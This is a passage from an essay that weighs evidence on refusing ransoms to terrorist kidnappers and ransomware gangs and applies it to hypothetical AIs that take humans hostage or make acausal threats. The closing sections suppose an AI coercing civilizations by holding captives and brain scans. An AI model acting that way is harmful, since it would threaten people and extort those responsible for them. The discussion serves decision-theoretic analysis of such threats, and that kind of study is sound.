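*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest statistical evidence for refusing. It uses a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events with some average rate and estimates when that rate jumped. The paper applies the model to three groups of countries between 1978 and 2013: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they do not pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries whose governments reportedly do pay, some of which are also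 in the EU group, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, gives the share of cases in which kidnappers obtained a concession:

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
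| The ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole study period. The median kidnapping rate for EU citizens rose 80 percent after 2006, and the rate for the ten ransom-paying countries rose 72 percent after 2008. Killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which Brandt and colleagues attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

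These estimates support the claim that payments bring more threats, but they are much too small to show that refusing is better. In the standard example, refusing is better only if paying would multiply the number of hostage-takings more than tenfold. A payer facing 18.7 kidnappings would spend 187 on ransoms, while a refuser facing 10 would lose hostages worth 1,000.

In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler describes the effect more starkly, saying that each concession leads to roughly one more kidnapping, so that governments are "essentially trading one for one". Taken literally, this would mean that a government that paid every time would never stop paying. If each ransom instead led to 0.87 further kidnappings, the government would pay an average of 7.7 ransoms for each original hostage. At 10 each, the total would be 77, still less than 100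 but not by much. The published estimates are about rates of kidnapping and may not support such a literal reading.

The estimates might also be too low for a policy of always paying. Even the ten paying countries made concessions in fewer than a quarter of cases, so nobody has observed how kidnappers would respond to a government that always gave in. At a 23.8 percent chance of payment, a kidnapper with the standard example's costs would lose 2.4 on average. The terrorists who kept kidnapping Europeans presumably had lower costs, received larger ransoms or wanted something besides ransom.

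Ransoms can also finance other attacks. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates received at least $125 million in ransoms between 2008 and 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. Jenkins says that ransoms became a main source of money for the affiliates in North Africa and Yemen. But they made up no more than an estimated 4 percent of ISIS's income in 2014, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*. Refusing to pay ISIS would therefore have done little to weaken it, and the same would be true of an AI that already controls a large territory.

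### What happened to the hostages

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, covers 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. It compares how many people were taken from each country and what happened to them. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

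Policy seemed to matter much more after hostages were captured. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from EU countries other than the UK, compared with 33 percent of the British and 25 percent of the Americans. ISIS alone showed a similar difference. It released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but murdered three of the four Americans it held there, and the fourth died in captivity.

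Loertscher and Milton (2015) found a similar pattern in *Held Hostage*, a study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Jenkins reports their calculation that jihadist groups executed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western hostages. For Britons the figure was 32 percent, while other kinds of kidnappers killed 6 percent of their British hostages.

Combining these rates with the estimates of Brandt and colleagues allows a rough comparison of how many hostages would be executed under each policy. Suppose jihadists take 100 people from a country that refuses to pay and execute 47. If paying increased the number of hostages by 87 percent and reduced the execution rate to 12 percent, they would take 187 people and execute about 22. Kidnappings would have to increase almost fourfold before paying led to as many executions as refusing. This comparison leaves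 out what the kidnappers do with the money and what the additional 87 people suffer in captivity.

The calculation also assumes that policy explains the difference in execution rates, which is only partly true. Jenkins points out that jihadists were intensely hostile to the United States and wanted revenge for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and its bombing of ISIS. A captor who wants to kill Americans might kill them even if the US government paid. Loertscher and Milton answer that France has a similar reputation among jihadists, who nonetheless release French hostages much more often.

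France also changed its policy in 2010, resolving to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues after it failed to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database came after that attempt. But the new policy combined refusing ransoms with using force. Of these twelve hostages, Germaneau was murdered after the raid, and four others died during rescue attempts or in reprisal for attempted or threatened raids. Attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists killed the hostage 20 percent of the time. In Yemen in 2014, the South African hostage Pierre Korkie died in an American raid hours before his captors were due to release him. They had already received a $200,000 ransom for him.

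### Why the studies disagree

Brandt and colleagues conclude that refusing prevents kidnappings, while New America sees no evidence that it protects Americans or Britons. They disagree partly because Brandt and colleagues estimate how a group's rate of kidnapping changes after concessions, whereas New America compares totals between countries. Sandler expects Americans to remain the most popular target whatever their government does, but thinks even more of them would be kidnapped if it paid, which a ranking of countries cannot test.

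The totals also don't account for how many people each country has in dangerous places. If there were five Americans in such places for every French citizen, 225 American and 143 French hostages would mean that a French citizen there was about three times as likely as an American to be taken hostage. Jenkins likewise suggests that Americans and Britons may top the list partly because so many of them are abroad.

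Brandt and colleagues' estimates have a similar weakness. Anecdotal evidence suggests that al-Qaeda took many hostages in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. The kidnapping rate for citizens of paying countries could therefore have risen because al-Qaeda became more active near them. Jenkins calls the findings robust but wants a closer look at circumstances like this.

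The samples also differ. Brandt and colleagues study politically motivated kidnappings up to 2013 and count 84 American victims since 2001. New America includes kidnappings by pirates and continues to 2016. Single events can distort the totals. Loertscher and Milton's figure for Italy includes 22 people taken together in Niger, and their figure for Turkey includes 77 taken in two incidents.

The most important disagreement for the hostage problem is over whether kidnappers know a target's nationality beforehand. Brandt and colleagues assume that they do. Loertscher and Milton think that kidnappers mostly seize whoever happens to be within reach, and that nationality affects what happens afterwards. Jenkins adds that criminal gangs sometimes take anyone they can and sell them to terrorists, who decide how to use them.

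A kidnapper who learns his hostages' nationalities only after capturing them resembles a policy-insensitive AI that discovers the payer only after taking hostages. American policy cannot influence whom he captures, but once he knows their nationalities, he may sell a French hostage and kill an American one. Jenkins attributes 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database to remote tribal groups or individuals, who probably did not understand the policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118. He thinks these were mostly criminals who wanted cash and would not have cared whether it came from a government or a family.

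Other kidnappers have aims they can achieve even if nobody pays. They may want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill someone and blame a stubborn government. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, terrorists usually begin with political demands and ask for money later as a "Plan B". ISIS held 17 hostages in Syria for months before demanding any ransom.

But a kidnapper who ignores each country's policy may still respond to how often foreigners in general are ransomed. Suppose a gang with the costs of the standard example takes foreigners at random. One in five is American and is never ransomed, and the rest are Europeans, who are ransomed 60 percent of the time. The gang's chance of payment is 48 percent, just above the 5/11 it needs, so it keeps taking both. If three in ten were American, the chance would fall to 42 percent and the gang would stop. Ransoms paid for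 Europeans can therefore lead gangs to kidnap Americans, and American refusals to pay can protect Europeans.

If kidnappers choose victims at random, comparisons between nationalities will find no effect of policy, even if ransoms attract many new kidnappers. Loertscher and Milton find little evidence that jihadists target particular nationalities, but they say that ransoms may still encourage groups to expand their operations. New America's finding is therefore much stronger evidence against the claim that a country protects its own citizens by refusing to pay than against the claim that ransoms encourage kidnapping.

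### How kidnappers responded in particular countries

Urban guerrillas in Brazil abducted the American ambassador in September 1969, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. Over the next 15 months, guerrillas kidnapped the Japanese consul general and the German and Swiss ambassadors. The government gave in each time, releasing 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Jenkins thinks the government's known willingness to make concessions encouraged the further kidnappings and the rising demands.

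The Barbary pirates of North Africa behaved similarly in the 1790s. According to War on the Rocks, Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews captured by pirates from Algiers. Pirates from Tripoli then demanded their own payment, and over the next 20 years pirates kidnapped another 700 Americans.

Refusing did not reliably stop kidnappings either. Uruguay's government refused to release prisoners in exchange for an American adviser in 1970, and the guerrillas killed him and went on kidnapping. Many of their kidnappings were for publicity and came with no demand. In Argentina, the government's refusal led guerrillas to kidnap company executives instead. The companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins suggests that the policy diverted the kidnappers instead of deterring them.

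The United States has had a declared policy of refusing kidnappers' demands since 1973, but the number of Americans kidnapped has not clearly changed as a result. The database records 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s. At about eight a year, the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. The policy was also hard for outsiders to understand. The government allowed families and companies to pay, welcomed concessions by other governments, and in the 1980s secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Kidnappers there released some hostages and took more, so they still had hostages to trade.

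Jenkins considers arresting kidnappers and destroying their groups more effective than any policy on concessions. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, often with the FBI's help, but kidnappers are likely to be caught and severely punished, which keeps kidnapping down. Brazil's guerrillas won every negotiation, but the government followed each release with mass arrests and eventually crushed them. Arrests also make it hard to credit a refusal policy for a decline in kidnappings, because the kidnappers may be in prison.

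### Bans on paying

A law against paying can make a refusal more believable by taking the choice away from someone who would be tempted to give in. Italy and Colombia banned ransom payments for a time, but the bans had little apparent effect on kidnapping. Jenkins warns that such laws may push negotiations into secrecy and make families criminals for trying to save their relatives.

Some governments have tried the same approach with ransomware, software that criminals use to lock victims' data until they pay. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 banned state agencies and local governments from paying. In July 2025, the UK government said it intended to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, and to make other victims notify the authorities before paying.

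The effect of these bans on attacks is difficult to isolate because victims do not always report attacks, and better backups or police operations can reduce them at the same time. Attackers who search the internet for badly protected systems may not learn that a victim is a public body until they have broken in. A ban then comes too late to prevent the attack, although it may persuade them to look for another victim. If only public bodies stop paying, attackers may turn to private companies, as Argentina's guerrillas did.

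Ransomware is more like the AI case than kidnapping is in one respect, because criminals can copy data before they lock it. They can then demand a second ransom for not publishing the copy, and the victim cannot check that they have deleted it. When Britain's National Crime Agency seized the systems of the LockBit gang in 2024, it found data belonging to victims who had already paid. Similarly, if an AI had scanned its captives' brains, a civilization that paid for their release could not check that the AI had deleted the scans.

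### What carries over to AIs

Policing is probably the largest difference. Nobody can arrest an AI that rules a distant planet, so q in Selten's game is zero unless the payer can retaliate. Selten ignores the cost of preparing a kidnapping, so without police his kidnapper always expects to profit. If preparations cost 4, as in the standard example, he still expects to profit when a is above one in 24. Payments to AIs might therefore attract many more new threateners than payments to kidnappers, who risk prison.

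Reputation would also work differently. Brazil's guerrillas could read about a successful kidnapping within days and try one themselves. News of a ransom paid to an AI might take millions of years to reach another AI, so the payment could do much less to encourage other threats. But a superintelligent AI might predict a civilization's policy accurately before making contact, and then it would not need the news. Human kidnappers often misunderstood American policy or refused to believe it. The estimated increase of 64 to 87 percent comes from people who could not make such predictions, so it gives little guidance about acausal threats.

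The lack of repeated contact also weakens the evidence in favour of paying. A group that kidnaps for money has to release most of its paid hostages, or the next family will not pay. This helps explain why so many European hostages came home. An AI that expects to collect a ransom only once has no such reason to keep its word, so a payer should not assume that it would release 81 percent of its hostages.

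Kidnappers who seize people first and find out later who will pay for them are the closest human counterpart to a policy-insensitive AI. Refusal policies did not stop them from capturing Americans, and probably made them more likely to kill those they captured. But these kidnappers had some idea that foreigners were worth money, and might not have taken anyone if nobody had ever paid. An AI that takes humans captive without imagining that anyone would pay for them is less sensitive to policy, so refusing to pay it would be even less likely to prevent the capture.
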